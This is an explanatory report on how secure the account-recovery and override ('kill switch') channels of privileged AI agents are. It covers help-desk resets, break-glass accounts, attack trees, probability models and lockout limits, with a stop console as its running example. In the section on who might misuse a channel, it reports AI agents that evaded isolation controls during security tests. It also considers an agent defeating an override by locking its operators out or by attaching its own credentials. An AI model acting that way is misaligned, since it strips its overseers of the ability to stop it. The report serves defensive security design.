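# How secure are the recovery and override channels of privileged AI systems?

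## What recovery and override channels are

Companies and governments now run AI systems that act on other systems. A *privileged AI system* can execute code, change records or use credentials, with permissions that an outsider lacks. It is usually an agent. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes an agent as an AI model plus a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. A system's *operators* are the people authorised to run, change or stop it, and a safety team is a group of operators whose task is to intervene.

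Operators normally reach the system by logging in to an account. Recovery and override channels are two other kinds of access, for when something has gone wrong. A *recovery channel* lets a person who can no longer use the normal login regain access, for example through a password reset. An *override channel* lets an authorised person stop, restrict or take over a running system.

The popular name for an override channel is "kill switch", an idea older than AI. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, cite refineries and chemical plants, where automatic safety systems halt a process under hazardous conditions. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, quotes Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, who contrasts the one big switch in a factory with AI, where a kill switch is still partly an aspiration. To stop an AI system, an operator usually sends a command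 over a network from an account, and cannot send it without access to that account.

### Who you are and what you may do

A login settles who you are (authentication) and, separately, what you may do (authorisation). Much of this vocabulary comes from guidelines published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Glossary* defines authenticating as proving possession and control of an *authenticator* that belongs to an account. An authenticator may be a password, a one-time code or a hardware key.

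Authentication shows only that someone knows the right string or holds the right object, not who that person is. A thief with the authenticator can therefore pass as easily as its owner, and so can anyone who persuades the service to attach a new authenticator to the account.

Authorisation is the decision to grant access, which software typically makes by checking the account's attributes. One operator's account may let her only read the agents' logs, while a colleague's lets him halt the agents. In an emergency, the first operator could log in successfully and still be unable to halt them.

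Authenticators rely on something you know, something you have or something you are, and services often ask for two of these, which must be of different kinds. NIST's *Digital Identity Model* counts a password and a PIN as a single factor because you know both.

### Passwords, codes, keys and tokens

NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* sets a minimum of 15 characters for a password used alone and eight for one used with another factor. Longer passwords are harder to guess, but length does not protect a user who types the password into a fake login page. Because the password is the same at every login, the thief can reuse it until somebody changes it.

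A one-time code works once and soon expires. An app or small device calculates the code from a stored secret and either the time or a counter, and often displays it as six digits. The service holds the same secret, repeats the calculation and compares the results. Alternatively, the service generates a code and sends it *out-of-band*, meaning over a separate channel such as a text message or phone call. NIST requires clock-based codes to change at least every two minutes, so a copied code is useful only briefly. An attacker can still use a fake login page to capture a code and pass it straight to the real site, which accepts it because the code isn't tied to the victim's own session.

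Hardware keys close that gap. The device holds a private key that never leaves it. At login the service sends a random challenge, the device signs it, and the service checks the signature against a matching public key, which need not be secret. Under WebAuthn, the web login standard, the device selects its key by the site's domain name, so a fake page gets nothing that works on the real one. Because the private key cannot be copied, it cannot be backed up either, and an operator who loses the device loses the key permanently.

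After a successful login, the service issues a *session token*, a secret that lets the user's software continue without a new login for each action. Browser cookies are the common example, and NIST's *Session Management* treats them as short-term secrets that are no substitute for an authenticator. Usually, anyone who presents the token can continue the session, so a thief who copies it doesn't need the password or hardware key and isn't stopped by a *lockout limit*, which blocks or slows further login attempts after a number of failures. Access tokens, which let an application act on a user's behalf, can stay valid long after the user has left.

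A *signing key* sits one level higher. Many organisations have a central service, the identity provider, that checks logins and issues signed tokens that other applications accept. Anyone who holds the signing key can produce these tokens without logging in. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) describes two cases. In the SolarWinds compromise, discovered in December 2020, attackers took over administrator accounts, gained access to the signing certificates and forged statements of identity that bypassed multi-factor login. In the other case, foreign actors had a stolen key that should have worked only for a vendor's commercial customers. Because of faulty checking, tokens signed with it also opened government mailboxes, and the attackers took more than 60,000 emails from one agency alone. The forged tokens bypassed the login,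 so any limit on failed attempts did not apply.

### Recovering an account, overriding a system

NIST defines account recovery as regaining an account after losing control of the authenticators it requires. The user repeats part of the original identity check, gets help from a contact named in advance, or enters a recovery code, and then adds a new authenticator. Under this definition, someone who forgets a password but can still log in another way is only replacing an authenticator, not recovering the account. This is one reason NIST wants users to keep at least two separate ways to log in.

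Recovery changes who can log in but doesn't affect a running agent, while an override changes what the agent does. When an override requires a login, recovery also changes who can use it.

Suppose an agent starts deleting records, and the operator on call finds that her hardware key is broken. The stop command still works, but before she can use it she must reach someone who can help, prove who she is, receive a new authenticator and log in. NIST expects recovery to be rare, less convenient than a login, and in some cases to involve long waits. A wait is a nuisance for an ordinary customer, but it may also protect the account by giving its true owner time to notice a fraud. In this operator's case, the agent keeps deleting records while she waits.

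Some overrides need no account. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that a local cutoff is probably technically trivial, because "you literally unplug a cable". That holds for someone who is next to the machine and knows it is the right one. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, with no single plug to pull. A company that rents its computing also has no cable within reach, and its nearest equivalent is its account with the cloud provider.

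### Two ways to fail

A channel can fail by letting an unauthorised party in (*wrongful access*) or by keeping an authorised party out (*loss of access*). Designers want to prevent both, but many measures that make one less likely make the other more likely.

The lockout limit is the clearest example. NIST allows at most 100 consecutive failures with a given authenticator on an account, after which the service must disable that authenticator. The number is a compromise, because a lower limit would stop a guesser sooner but force more operators who mistype to recover their accounts. An attacker can also lock out the real operator by deliberately entering wrong passwords until the limit is reached.

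Stricter identity checks involve the same trade-off. For accounts at its highest levels of assurance, NIST requires recovery to include a biometric comparison with a sample taken during a supervised, on-site session. This stops an impostor on the telephone, but it may also stop an operator in a hotel room at night. Spare credentials, such as a second key or a recovery code kept in a drawer, let an operator who has lost the first key regain access, but they also give a thief another credential to steal.

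*Revocation* means making a credential invalid before it expires. When a credential may be compromised, someone has to decide whether to risk leaving it valid or risk cancelling a good one by mistake. NIST judges that leaving a compromised authenticator valid usually does more harm. That seems right for most accounts, but it is less clear for the only operator on shift while an agent is misbehaving, because a mistaken cancellation removes her override just when she needs it.

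Not every safeguard creates this conflict. NIST also requires the service to notify the account holder of every recovery, which helps expose a fraudulent one and barely inconveniences an honest user. Measures like this are worth having whatever else an organisation decides.

The harm from each failure depends on what the login gives access to. An intruder who can only stop agents can still do damage because, as IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* notes, shutting down an AI model could disrupt critical services that rely on it. An intruder who can also restart agents or widen their permissions can do much more damage. Loss of access does no harm until someone needs the channel, so it can go unnoticed for months.

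### Who might misuse a channel

An outsider starts with no permissions. He can guess or steal a credential, or he can talk somebody into issuing him a new one.

An insider already has some legitimate access, for example as an operator, a help-desk employee who can reset other people's logins, or an administrator of the identity provider. Better authentication does little against her, because she is who she claims to be. Authorisation constrains her, above all by limiting what one person can do alone.

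The AI system itself is the newer possibility. NIST's digital identity guidelines are about people, and the NIST glossary defines a "subject", as those guidelines use the term, as a natural person. But AI agents also hold credentials. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to tools and data, uses access tokens to authorise them. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public about the unsolved problems: how an organisation should issue, update and revoke an agent's keys, how it can limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what the agent will have to do, and how it should handle authority that a person delegates to an agent. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which runs the project, was still soliciting comments in November 2026,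 according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

An agent of this kind has the access of an insider but not the authority. The uses that Booth and colleagues list include taking security actions and helping to deploy software, and an agent doing either might have permissions over the systems that an override depends on. In July 2026, during internal security tests, some of OpenAI's agents evaded controls meant to isolate them and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI system can also defeat an override channel without breaking into it, because it keeps running if its actions lock the operators out.

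### The stop console

Suppose a company runs a fleet of AI agents on rented cloud computers to repair software, update customer records and place orders with suppliers. Its safety team has a web console from which a member can pause one agent, halt the whole fleet and withdraw the agents' credentials.

Vendors already sell products of this sort. Axios reports that Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account, then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* describes another product, which terminates agents, prevents them from restarting and cuts off their network access. These descriptions come largely from the vendors and concern what happens after an operator has reached the controls.

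The safety team can reach its console in three ways. Each is an *access path*, a complete sequence of steps that ends in control.

- The normal path is the login. A member enters a password and touches a hardware key. After a set number of consecutive failures, the lockout limit disables both.
- A member who has lost the key, or has run into the lockout limit, can telephone the help desk. An employee there checks the caller's identity, sets a new password and attaches a new key to the account, and the caller logs in with them. NIST does not count recovery through a staff member among its four general classes of recovery method, but permits it if the organisation has analysed the risk and documented the procedure.
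- The company also keeps an *emergency account*, which practitioners call a break-glass account. It belongs to no one person, it can stop everything, and its credentials lie in a safe. It exists for the day when the normal login fails, perhaps for the whole team at once because the identity provider is down.

If asked how well it protects the console, the company would probably describe the login accurately, including its hardware key and strict limit on failed attempts. That limit doesn't stop a caller who talks the help desk into a reset, because the caller never has to guess a password. Allowing more attempts wouldn't help a team whose identity provider is down. Does the lockout limit or the reset path determine how hard the console is to enter? Does either determine whether the safety team can regain control?

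## How access paths combine: weakest-link analysis

The stop console has three access paths, and either an intruder or the safety team can control it through any one of them. The company therefore has to keep intruders out of all three, and security engineers call this the weakest-link problem. But the safety team loses control of the console only if all three paths fail.

### Steps and alternatives

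AND joins the steps within a path. To log in to the console, a member needs the password AND the hardware key, so a thief who has only the password can't get in this way. Adding a step never makes a path easier for a thief.

OR joins alternative paths. The thief can go through the login OR the help desk OR the emergency account. Adding an alternative never makes the console harder to enter, since he can always ignore it. For the whole console:

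control ⇐ (password AND hardware key) OR (help-desk reset) OR (emergency credentials)

The arrow means that whatever stands on its right is enough to obtain what stands on its left.

A password reset usually doesn't grant access by itself, because the caller still has to log in afterwards. *Web password recovery* (Al Maqbali and Mitchell, 2018) describes recovery as a fallback with its own vulnerabilities. An impostor who resets a user's password may log in as that user, or may only lock the user out.

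Anyone who persuades the console's help desk to reset the login gets both the password and the hardware key at once, so the login is only as strong as the reset. The expression "password AND hardware key" therefore reduces to "help-desk reset".

### A second factor that resets the first

Websites make the same mistake with text messages. Wang, Arora and Reiter (2025), in *The 2FA Illusion*, work through a site that asks for a password and a code sent by text message. (2FA is short for two-factor authentication.) Write X for access to the account, P for the password and S for the text message:

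X ⇐ P AND S

The site also lets users who have forgotten their password set a new one with a code sent by text message:

P ⇐ S

Replacing P with S in the login rule gives X ⇐ S AND S, which is just X ⇐ S. A thief who has taken over the phone number can pass both checks by requesting a reset code, choosing a new password and then requesting a login code. The honest user still has to enter a password as well as a code at every login, but she gets no more protection than the text message alone would give her.

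The substitution is easy to do by hand with two rules, but real sites offer several second factors and several kinds of reset. Wang and colleagues therefore simplified the rules with Karnaugh maps, a grid method that circuit designers use to reduce a logical expression to a short equivalent.

They applied it to 50 major websites in six industries, including shopping, financial services and email, between August and October 2024. On each site, a researcher logged in to an account, pretended to have forgotten the password, switched on two-factor login if the site offered it, and then pretended to forget the password again. A second researcher repeated the procedure independently. Of the 50 sites, 49 allowed login with a single factor. Two-factor login was available on 33, and only one required it when the user opened the account.

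Of the 49 single-factor sites, access to the user's email opened eight (16.3%) without a reset and 44 (89.8%) with one. Access to the user's text messages opened eight without a reset and 31 (63.3%) with one. The email result fits an earlier study that Wang and colleagues cite, in which Amft and colleagues regained about half of their locked test accounts through email alone.

A passkey is a key pair like the one in a hardware key, though it is often stored on a phone or synchronised between devices through a cloud account. Passkeys opened 15 of the 49 sites both with and without resets, because no site accepted a passkey for resetting a password.

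More troubling, Wang and colleagues could still reset the password with a single factor on 21 of the 33 sites (63.6%) where the user had switched on two-factor login. Email alone was enough on 18 of those 21.

Not all 21 sites can be opened with one factor. If email resets the password but the login also asks for a code from an app, a thief still needs both the mailbox and the app. A single factor is enough only where it both resets the password and serves as the second factor at login. After substitution, that was true of 12 sites, or 36.4%.

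The share rises to 60.6% if one also counts the sites where a passkey alone is enough, but 36.4% is the better figure for the damage that resets do. Wang and colleagues treat a passkey as one factor because they count only what a website can verify, although a passkey normally works only after its owner has entered a PIN or given a fingerprint on the device.

For an organisation with a help desk, the study's reasoning applies better than its percentages. The sites in the sample are popular consumer services, and a company may configure internal systems such as the stop console more carefully. But the researchers did not contact customer support on any site, so their figures leave out the path that worries the console's owner. They also left out stolen session cookies.

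### Sufficient and necessary

A set of factors is *sufficient* if anyone who holds it can get in, and a factor is *necessary* if nobody can get in without it. Someone who looks only at the login page can easily miss the difference.

Take another example from Wang and colleagues. The login again needs a password and a text message, but this time email (E) resets the password:

X ⇐ P AND S

P ⇐ E

The password looks necessary, since every login asks for it. But email can supply a new one, so the full rule is:

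X ⇐ S AND (P OR E)

An intruder needs the text message to get in, although it is not enough on its own. The password is neither necessary nor sufficient. Protecting the phone number therefore makes every path harder, whereas paying for training in better passwords does nothing about the paths that don't require one.

The same rule applies to the account's owner, who also needs any factor that an intruder cannot do without. She can recover from a forgotten password as long as she has both her mailbox and her phone, but if she loses the phone number, she is locked out. Losing the factor that best protects the account therefore harms her most.

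Factors that look separate may also be on the same device. On 23 of the 33 sites that offered two-factor login (69.7%), control of the user's phone was enough to get into an account, because the phone held the text messages, the authenticator app and the passkeys. If the phone also gave access to email, this was enough on all 33.

### Attack trees

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) models a threat as a tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it branching out below. Each branch divides further until it ends in concrete acts, such as stealing a key. Where a goal has several branches, the attacker needs either all of them (AND) or any one of them (OR).

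The tree is more useful when each node has a value. In a patent filed in December 1996, Schneier allowed this value to be as simple as "feasible" or "infeasible", or to be a cost, a time or a probability. The value of the top node then indicates how secure the whole system is.

Suppose, for illustration, that stealing a console password costs an attacker $500, stealing a hardware key costs $20,000, deceiving the help desk costs $2,000, and getting into the safe costs $30,000. The login path requires both the password and the key (AND), so it costs $20,500. The attacker needs only one of the three paths (OR), so control of the console costs $2,000, the price of the cheapest path. Even if the company bought hardware keys that were twice as hard to steal, control of the console would still cost $2,000.

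In its strictest form, weakest-link reasoning assumes an attacker who knows the price of every path and always picks the cheapest. Real attackers know less, and some will try the login first because they can see it. A company that wants to know how likely a break-in is by any path needs probabilities.

### The chance that somebody gets in

Let p_i be the probability that an unauthorised party gets through path number i within a year. The path holds with probability 1 − p_i. If the paths are independent, meaning that what happens on one tells you nothing about the others, the chance that all of them hold is the product of these numbers. The chance that at least one gives way is what remains:

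P(wrongful access) = 1 − Π(1 − p_i)

The sign Π means "multiply together for every path".

The following figures for the stop console are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. In a given year, a thief has a 5% chance of getting a member's password and a 2% chance of getting her hardware key. He needs both to log in, so if the two thefts are independent, the login path has a 5% × 2% = 0.1% chance of being compromised. The help-desk reset has a 2% chance and the emergency account 0.3%. If the three paths are also independent, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − (0.999 × 0.98 × 0.997), or about 2.39% a year.

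The company has money for one improvement. The table gives the result of each choice.

| Choice | Login | Help-desk reset | Emergency account | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.1% | 2% | 0.3% | 2.39% |
| Login ten times stronger | 0.01% | 2% | 0.3% | 2.30% |
| Emergency account ten times stronger | 0.1% | 2% | 0.03% | 2.13% |
| Reset ten times stronger | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.60% |
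| No help-desk reset at all | 0.1% | none | 0.3% | 0.40% |

Making the login ten times stronger lowers the total by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and even an unbeatable login would leave it at 2.29%. The same tenfold improvement to the reset cuts the total by three quarters.

A stricter lockout limit affects only the login path, so on these figures it could remove at most that 0.1%. The company may still need a limit, because with unlimited guesses and a weak password, the login might become the weakest of the three paths.

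Strengthening the weakest path can make another path the weakest. Once the reset stands at 0.2%, the emergency account at 0.3% contributes the most risk, and further work on the help desk reduces the total only slightly. A company that fixed its reset procedure some years ago may now be strengthening the wrong path, as it did when it spent everything on the login.

### The chance that nobody can get in

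The safety team may need the help-desk reset, so it may be unwise to abolish it on the basis of the table's last row.

An extra access path helps an intruder, but it also helps the team, which loses access only when every path is unavailable at once. If path i is unavailable for a share q_i of the time, and the paths fail independently, the team has no access for a share of the time equal to Π q_i. Suppose, again for illustration, that the login is unavailable 1% of the time, the help desk 5% and the emergency account 2%. All three are then unavailable together 0.001% of the time, or about five minutes a year. Without the help desk, the figure rises to 0.02%, or nearly two hours a year.

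AND also has the opposite effect from OR here. An operator who needs a password, a key and a working phone can't log in if any of the three is missing, so each step that obstructs a thief can also lock out the operator.

Five minutes a year sounds very good, and it is probably wrong. The login consults the company's identity provider. The help-desk employee uses the identity provider to attach a new hardware key. Now suppose that whoever set up the emergency account created it inside the identity provider as well. Write D for a working identity provider, and the team's three paths become:

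control ⇐ D AND (login OR help-desk reset OR emergency account)

Access now requires D. It is a *common dependency*, a component whose failure disables several access paths at once. If the identity provider is down 0.5% of the time, the team has no access for at least 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. That is 500 times the estimate that assumes the paths fail independently, even though each path on its own is as reliable as before.

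The help desk is also less useful when the paths share a dependency. If the paths are independent, abolishing it makes a total loss of access twenty times as likely, but if they all need the identity provider, the probability stays close to 0.5% with or without it. The company would then be accepting most of its 2.39% risk of a break-in for a path that doesn't work during an identity provider outage, the most likely emergency. The help desk would still serve an individual member who has lost her key, which is a good reason to have one.

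A new path helps most if it avoids the shared component, even if it isn't very reliable. Suppose the company opens a separate account with its cloud provider, outside its own identity provider, and this account fails 10% of the time. If those failures are unrelated to the outages, the total falls from 0.5% to about 0.05%. An almost perfect fourth path through the identity provider would leave it at 0.5%. The separate account also gives an intruder another way in, so the company has to add its p_i to the first calculation.

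### Tracing what each path rests on

Finding a common dependency requires tracing every access path down to the devices, accounts and objects it relies on. *User Account Access Graphs* (Hammann, Radomirović and colleagues, 2019) introduced a formal method for this. An account access graph records a person's accounts, devices, credentials, keys and documents, and how they give access to one another. It also covers physical access, because a thief who can open a letterbox may find credentials that arrived by post. An analyst can use the same graph to find both security weaknesses and the risk of losing access. The method suits organisations as well as individuals. In *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs*, Radomirović notes that attackers have taken over accounts by exploiting some combinations of connections, and that owners have lost access because they lacked others.

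Büttner and Gruschka (2024), in *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings on the Security*, applied the method to real people's accounts. They asked 94 Google users and 91 Apple users which login and recovery methods they had set up and, more unusually, which device each method depended on.

One of their examples shows why that second question is important. A user can enter her account with a remembered password plus a code from her tablet or her phone. She can also recover it with her phone. At first sight she has plenty of options:

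(memory AND (tablet OR phone)) OR phone

But the phone already suffices on its own, so the option "memory AND phone" adds nothing. The expression reduces to:

(memory AND tablet) OR phone

She can lose any one thing and still get in. If she loses the phone and the tablet, or loses the phone and forgets the password, she can't.

Ten of the Google users and 17 of the Apple users were worse off, because losing one thing could lock them out. In 26 of these 27 cases, it was their main phone. Büttner and Gruschka point out that the service provider can't detect this. It knows that a user has registered an authenticator app and a phone number, but not that both are on the same phone. A company can't tell this from its console's settings page either.

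The same researchers also rated each account's security as low, medium or high. They gave an AND the rating of its strongest part, since an intruder must get past every part, and an OR the rating of its weakest. No Google account scored high and most scored low, while most Apple accounts scored medium. Much of the difference arises because many Google users had registered a recovery email address, and Büttner and Gruschka assumed a low rating for every such address because they did not know how well its owner protected it. The scale is also coarse, because two medium steps together score no better than one. The findings about lost phones don't depend on these ratings, so they are more reliable, although the sample is small and the participants reported their own settings.

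People don't always fix a weak point when they see it. *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected* (Hammann, Crabb and colleagues, 2022) used account graphs with 20 participants and found that concerns about usability and privacy kept them from improving their security.

### One key or two?

The calculations so far have treated wrongful access and loss of access separately. *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design* (Eyal, 2021) combines the two. A cryptocurrency wallet is a clean test case because nobody can restore the owner's lost keys or reverse a payment made by a thief.

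Eyal puts every key in one of four states. A key is *safe* if only the owner has it and *lost* if nobody has it. It is *leaked* if the owner and an attacker both have it, and *stolen* if only the attacker has it. The wallet succeeds if the owner can open it and the attacker can't, and fails otherwise.

Suppose that the owner has two keys with the same probabilities. If the wallet needs both, it succeeds when both are safe, or when one is safe and the other has leaked, because the attacker then has only half of what he needs:

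P(success, both keys needed) = safe² + 2 × safe × leaked

If either key opens the wallet, it succeeds when both are safe, or when one is safe and the other is lost:

P(success, either key enough) = safe² + 2 × safe × lost

With only one key, the chance of success is just the probability that it is safe.

If each key has a 1% chance of being lost, 1% of being leaked and 1% of being stolen, one key fails 3% of the time. Two keys fail about 4% of the time, whether access requires both or just one, so the owner is better off with a single key. Two keys do worse because a stolen key locks the owner out if both are required and lets the thief in if either is enough. More generally, Eyal shows that with two such keys available, using only one is best whenever the gap between the probabilities of loss and leakage is smaller than the probability of theft.

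If the chance of loss rises to 5%, one key fails 7% of the time. Two keys fail about 4.2% of the time if either is enough, and nearly 12% if the owner needs both. A spare is then well worth having because loss has become the main danger.

Schneier (2022) notes in *A Taxonomy of Access Control* that the four states apply to accounts and similar things as well as to keys. With a console, unlike a wallet, the company can revoke a stolen key once it knows of the theft. Eyal's result therefore applies to consoles mainly when nobody notices the theft in time.

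*Asynchronous Authentication* (Mouallem and Eyal, 2023) proves that no rule for combining credentials is best whatever the probabilities, at least where a service can't count on messages arriving within a known time. For any two rules that differ, leaving aside those that admit everybody or nobody, each succeeds in some situation where the other fails. If two credentials each have a 10% chance of being lost and no other fault, accepting either one raises the chance of success from 90% to 99%. But if one credential may be lost and the other may leak, each with a 10% chance, no combination of the two does better than 90%.

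This is a useful warning against general advice such as "always add a factor" or "always keep a spare". But the best rule is hard for a designer to choose, because it depends on probabilities that hardly anyone has measured. Eyal calls for user studies to estimate them.

### What the probabilities leave out

Independence is the assumption most likely to be false, but the error matters more in some cases than in others. The console's three paths have probabilities of wrongful access of 0.1%, 2% and 0.3%. However the paths depend on each other, the chance that at least one allows wrongful access must be between 2%, the largest of the three figures, and 2.4%, their sum. The estimate of 2.39%, which assumes independence, may therefore be slightly high, but it can't be far off.

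The risk of losing all access depends heavily on whether the paths fail together. If three paths are unavailable 1%, 5% and 2% of the time, all three could be down at once between 0% and 1% of the time. Assuming the failures are independent gives an estimate of 0.001%, which could be a thousand times too low. A company that has time to investigate only one kind of dependence should therefore look for whatever could disable all its paths at once.

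Dependence within a path also increases the risk. The login's 0.1% came from multiplying the chances of two separate thefts. If a member keeps her hardware key in the same bag as a notebook with her password, one theft may yield both, and the login's probability could rise to 2%, bringing the console's total to about 4.2%. Eyal acknowledges that his model also omits such dependence, which could arise if an owner keeps two keys in one place or two employees defect together.

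In 1999 Schneier complained that "security" means little until one asks "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?" A single probability for each path specifies neither the attacker nor the time period.

The ranking of the paths from weakest to strongest can change completely depending on the attacker. *Comparative Analysis and Framework Evaluating Mimicry-Resistant and Invisible Web Authentication Schemes* (Alaca, Abdou and van Oorschot, 2019) ranks attacks by how easily they scale. An attacker can guess passwords for many accounts and send fake login pages to people anywhere, but must get close to a particular person to steal a device. A criminal abroad may have a fair chance with the help desk and almost none with the safe, while the reverse is true for a cleaner with a key to the office. An AI agent that already has permission to administer the identity provider might need none of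 the three paths, because it could attach a new key to an account itself.

Averaging these attackers into one figure hides the one who matters most. O'Reilly's *An Alternative* recommends a separate attack tree for each realistic type of attacker, since a price that assumes hired help means little for a skilled intruder who does the work himself. Attackers also adapt. If the company makes its reset ten times stronger, some who would have called the help desk will try something else, so the total may not fall all the way to 0.60%.

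Some services also demand more proof when a request looks suspicious, for example because it comes from an unfamiliar device. According to *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* (2024), Google, Amazon and LinkedIn all did this during account recovery. Google might ask for background knowledge or a second factor the user had already set up, while Amazon and LinkedIn showed a puzzle meant to stop automated requests. Such a puzzle won't stop a patient human impostor. Büttner and Gruschka's graphs can't represent checks that apply only to some requests, and Wang and colleagues left these checks out of their study. Some of the resets that Wang and colleagues counted as needing one factor may therefore demand more from a stranger than from the researchers.

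A fixed set of paths also does not show what an intruder can do once inside. The intruder may add their own hardware key to the account and remove the owner's, locking the owner out within minutes. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs* (Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, 2024) extends the graphs to track how users and attackers add and remove credentials over time.

How long a break-in lasts matters because it does no harm if somebody stops it in time. Suppose that every reset of a console login takes effect only after a day, and that the help desk alerts the whole safety team at once. If the team recognises and cancels three out of four fraudulent resets, the risk from this path falls from 2% to 0.5%, and the total for the console falls from 2.39% to about 0.90%, even though the help desk is as easy to deceive as before. A thief who steals a password and a key may halt the whole fleet before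 anyone notices the theft. A path with a delay and an alert can therefore be safer than one that gives immediate access without an alert, even if more people could get through it.

The delay has to come before the intruder gains control, since halting the fleet then takes only seconds. It also holds up the honest operator, who may not have a day to spare. The warning must travel by a route the intruder doesn't control. Wang and colleagues point out that a thief who holds the user's mailbox or phone can delete the notice of a reset, or permanently turn off such notices, before the user sees anything.

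## Lockout limits: what a cap on failed attempts achieves

The lockout limit on the stop console's login protects against little besides guessing. The service counts the wrong passwords and codes submitted for each account. Once the count reaches the limit, the service blocks further attempts, slows them down or requires more proof of identity.

### What the service counts

Counting failed attempts on each account stops an attacker who tries many passwords on one account. It does little against an attacker who tries one common password on thousands of accounts, because each account has only one failure. The service can instead count failures by source, usually the internet address, but attackers often have many addresses. In *How bad is a bad password really?* (2025), the digital agency dxw set up weak accounts on a WordPress site and recorded 1,980 login attempts from 470 addresses in about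 600 hours. That is an average of about four attempts per address, so a limit of ten failures per address might have stopped very few. Attackers got into all but one of the weak accounts within hours. They took four hours and 13 minutes to get into the account "administrator", which had the password "password".

Counting failed attempts by source address can also block innocent people, since everyone in an office may share one. *SafeKeeper* (2017), a design for protecting passwords on web servers, counts by account partly so that one user's attempts don't slow down another's.

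The events that reset a failed-attempt counter matter as much as the limit, because each reset gives an attacker, as well as the user, a full set of attempts again. Strivacity's *Brute-force protections* describes a login product that resets its counters when the user logs in, when a temporary lock expires or when an administrator unlocks the account.

When failed attempts reach the limit, a service may delay the next attempt, require a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop software), block the account temporarily, or block it until somebody intervenes. For *Will Any Password Do?* (2018), researchers pretended to have forgotten their own passwords on 12 services and encountered CAPTCHAs, temporary blocks and full lockouts. Large services combined several of these measures, while smaller sites tended to lock the account and involve the user. Most sites may not limit attempts. *A Large-Scale Measurement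 of Website Login Policies* tested 18,000 sites and found that only 25% to 30% did.

### NIST's limit of 100

The current US rule, the cap of 100 consecutive failures described earlier, is in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). Once the service disables an authenticator, the owner can't use it again until she reattaches it to the account. If the failures involved two authenticators, such as a password and a hardware key, the service must disable both.

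Agencies may set a lower limit. NIST illustrated the risk of a correct guess with 100 attempts at a six-digit code.

NIST also suggests three optional measures that make it harder for an attacker to lock out the real user:

- The service can set a challenge that detects bots before it accepts an attempt.
- It can make the user wait after each failure, with waits that grow as the count approaches the limit, for example from 30 seconds up to an hour.
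- It can compare an attempt with the user's normal behaviour, using her internet address, location, browser or the timing of requests.

Different limits apply to secrets that never leave the user's device. A PIN that unlocks a hardware key can be entered incorrectly at most ten times in a row, and the key normally has to keep the count. A fingerprint or face check allows five consecutive failures, or ten if the system can detect fakes. After that, the user must wait at least 30 seconds before each attempt, up to an overall limit of 50 failures, or 100 with fake detection.

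### Guessing a random code

If a code has N equally likely values and an attacker can try g of them, the chance of success is g/N. A six-digit code has a million values, so 100 guesses have a 0.01% chance of success. If the service allows for slow clocks by accepting three neighbouring codes at once, the chance triples to 0.03%.

With 100 guesses, an attacker has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening any one account, which is a small risk. But an attacker who doesn't mind which account he opens can make 100 guesses at each of 10,000 accounts. He can expect to open about one, and has a 63% chance of opening at least one. If 20 operators can each halt the fleet from the stop console, he has about a 0.2% chance of guessing at least one of their codes.

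These figures assume that the attacker gets only one allowance. Suppose that a service permits five guesses at each code but resets the count whenever it sends a new one. Each code then falls with probability 5/1,000,000, and after 10,000 codes the attacker's chance of success is:

1 − (1 − 5/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 4.9%

In this example, a limit of five gives the attacker almost 500 times the chance of success that NIST's limit of 100 would, though it looks stricter, because each new code resets the count. For codes sent out-ofband, NIST prevents this by requiring systems to carry the count over to each new code. The owner might also notice 10,000 text messages, but not if the attacker works while she sleeps and succeeds early.

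A second loophole is harder to close. NIST's limit covers only consecutive failures, and the service should disregard earlier ones once the owner logs in. An attacker can therefore make 99 guesses, wait for the owner to log in, and start again. If the owner logs in every day, the attacker gets about 36,000 guesses a year. That gives a 3.6% chance of guessing a random six-digit PIN that never changes, unless increasing delays between attempts or an alert stop the attacker first. A service can reduce this risk by keeping a second count of all failures over a month or a year, which a successful login doesn't reset.

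### Guessing what a person chose

People don't choose passwords and PINs at random, so an attacker starts with the most common ones. For *This PIN Can Be Easily Guessed*, Markert, Bailey and colleagues (2020) asked 1,220 people to choose a PIN for unlocking a smartphone. They then simulated an attacker who knew nothing about the owner and tried PINs in order of their popularity in older collections. The table compares the results with those of the same number of guesses at randomly chosen PINs.

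| Secret | 10 guesses | 30 guesses | 100 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random six-digit PIN | 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.01% |
| Six-digit PIN chosen by a person | 6.5% | 8.9% | 13.3% |
| Random four-digit PIN | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Four-digit PIN chosen by a person | 4.6% | 7.6% | 16.2% |

The six-digit PINs that people chose were not measurably more secure than the four-digit ones, as none of the differences was statistically significant. Markert and colleagues suggest that people have many four-digit numbers to draw on, such as dates, but few six-digit ones, so they fall back on sequences like 123456.

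Lowering the limit from 100 guesses to ten cuts the risk to a random code by a factor of ten, but it only halves the risk to a six-digit PIN that somebody chose, because attackers try the likeliest PINs first.

Banning common choices works better, if the list is long enough. When Markert and colleagues banned 2,740 of the 10,000 possible four-digit PINs, 100 guesses found only one of 127 PINs. Participants took 25 seconds to choose a PIN instead of eight. Apple's list of 274 banned PINs made no significant difference. NIST requires services to check new passwords against a similar list, which should cover the guesses an attacker is likely to make before he reaches the limit. A much longer list adds little, because the limit stops him before he tries the extra passwords.

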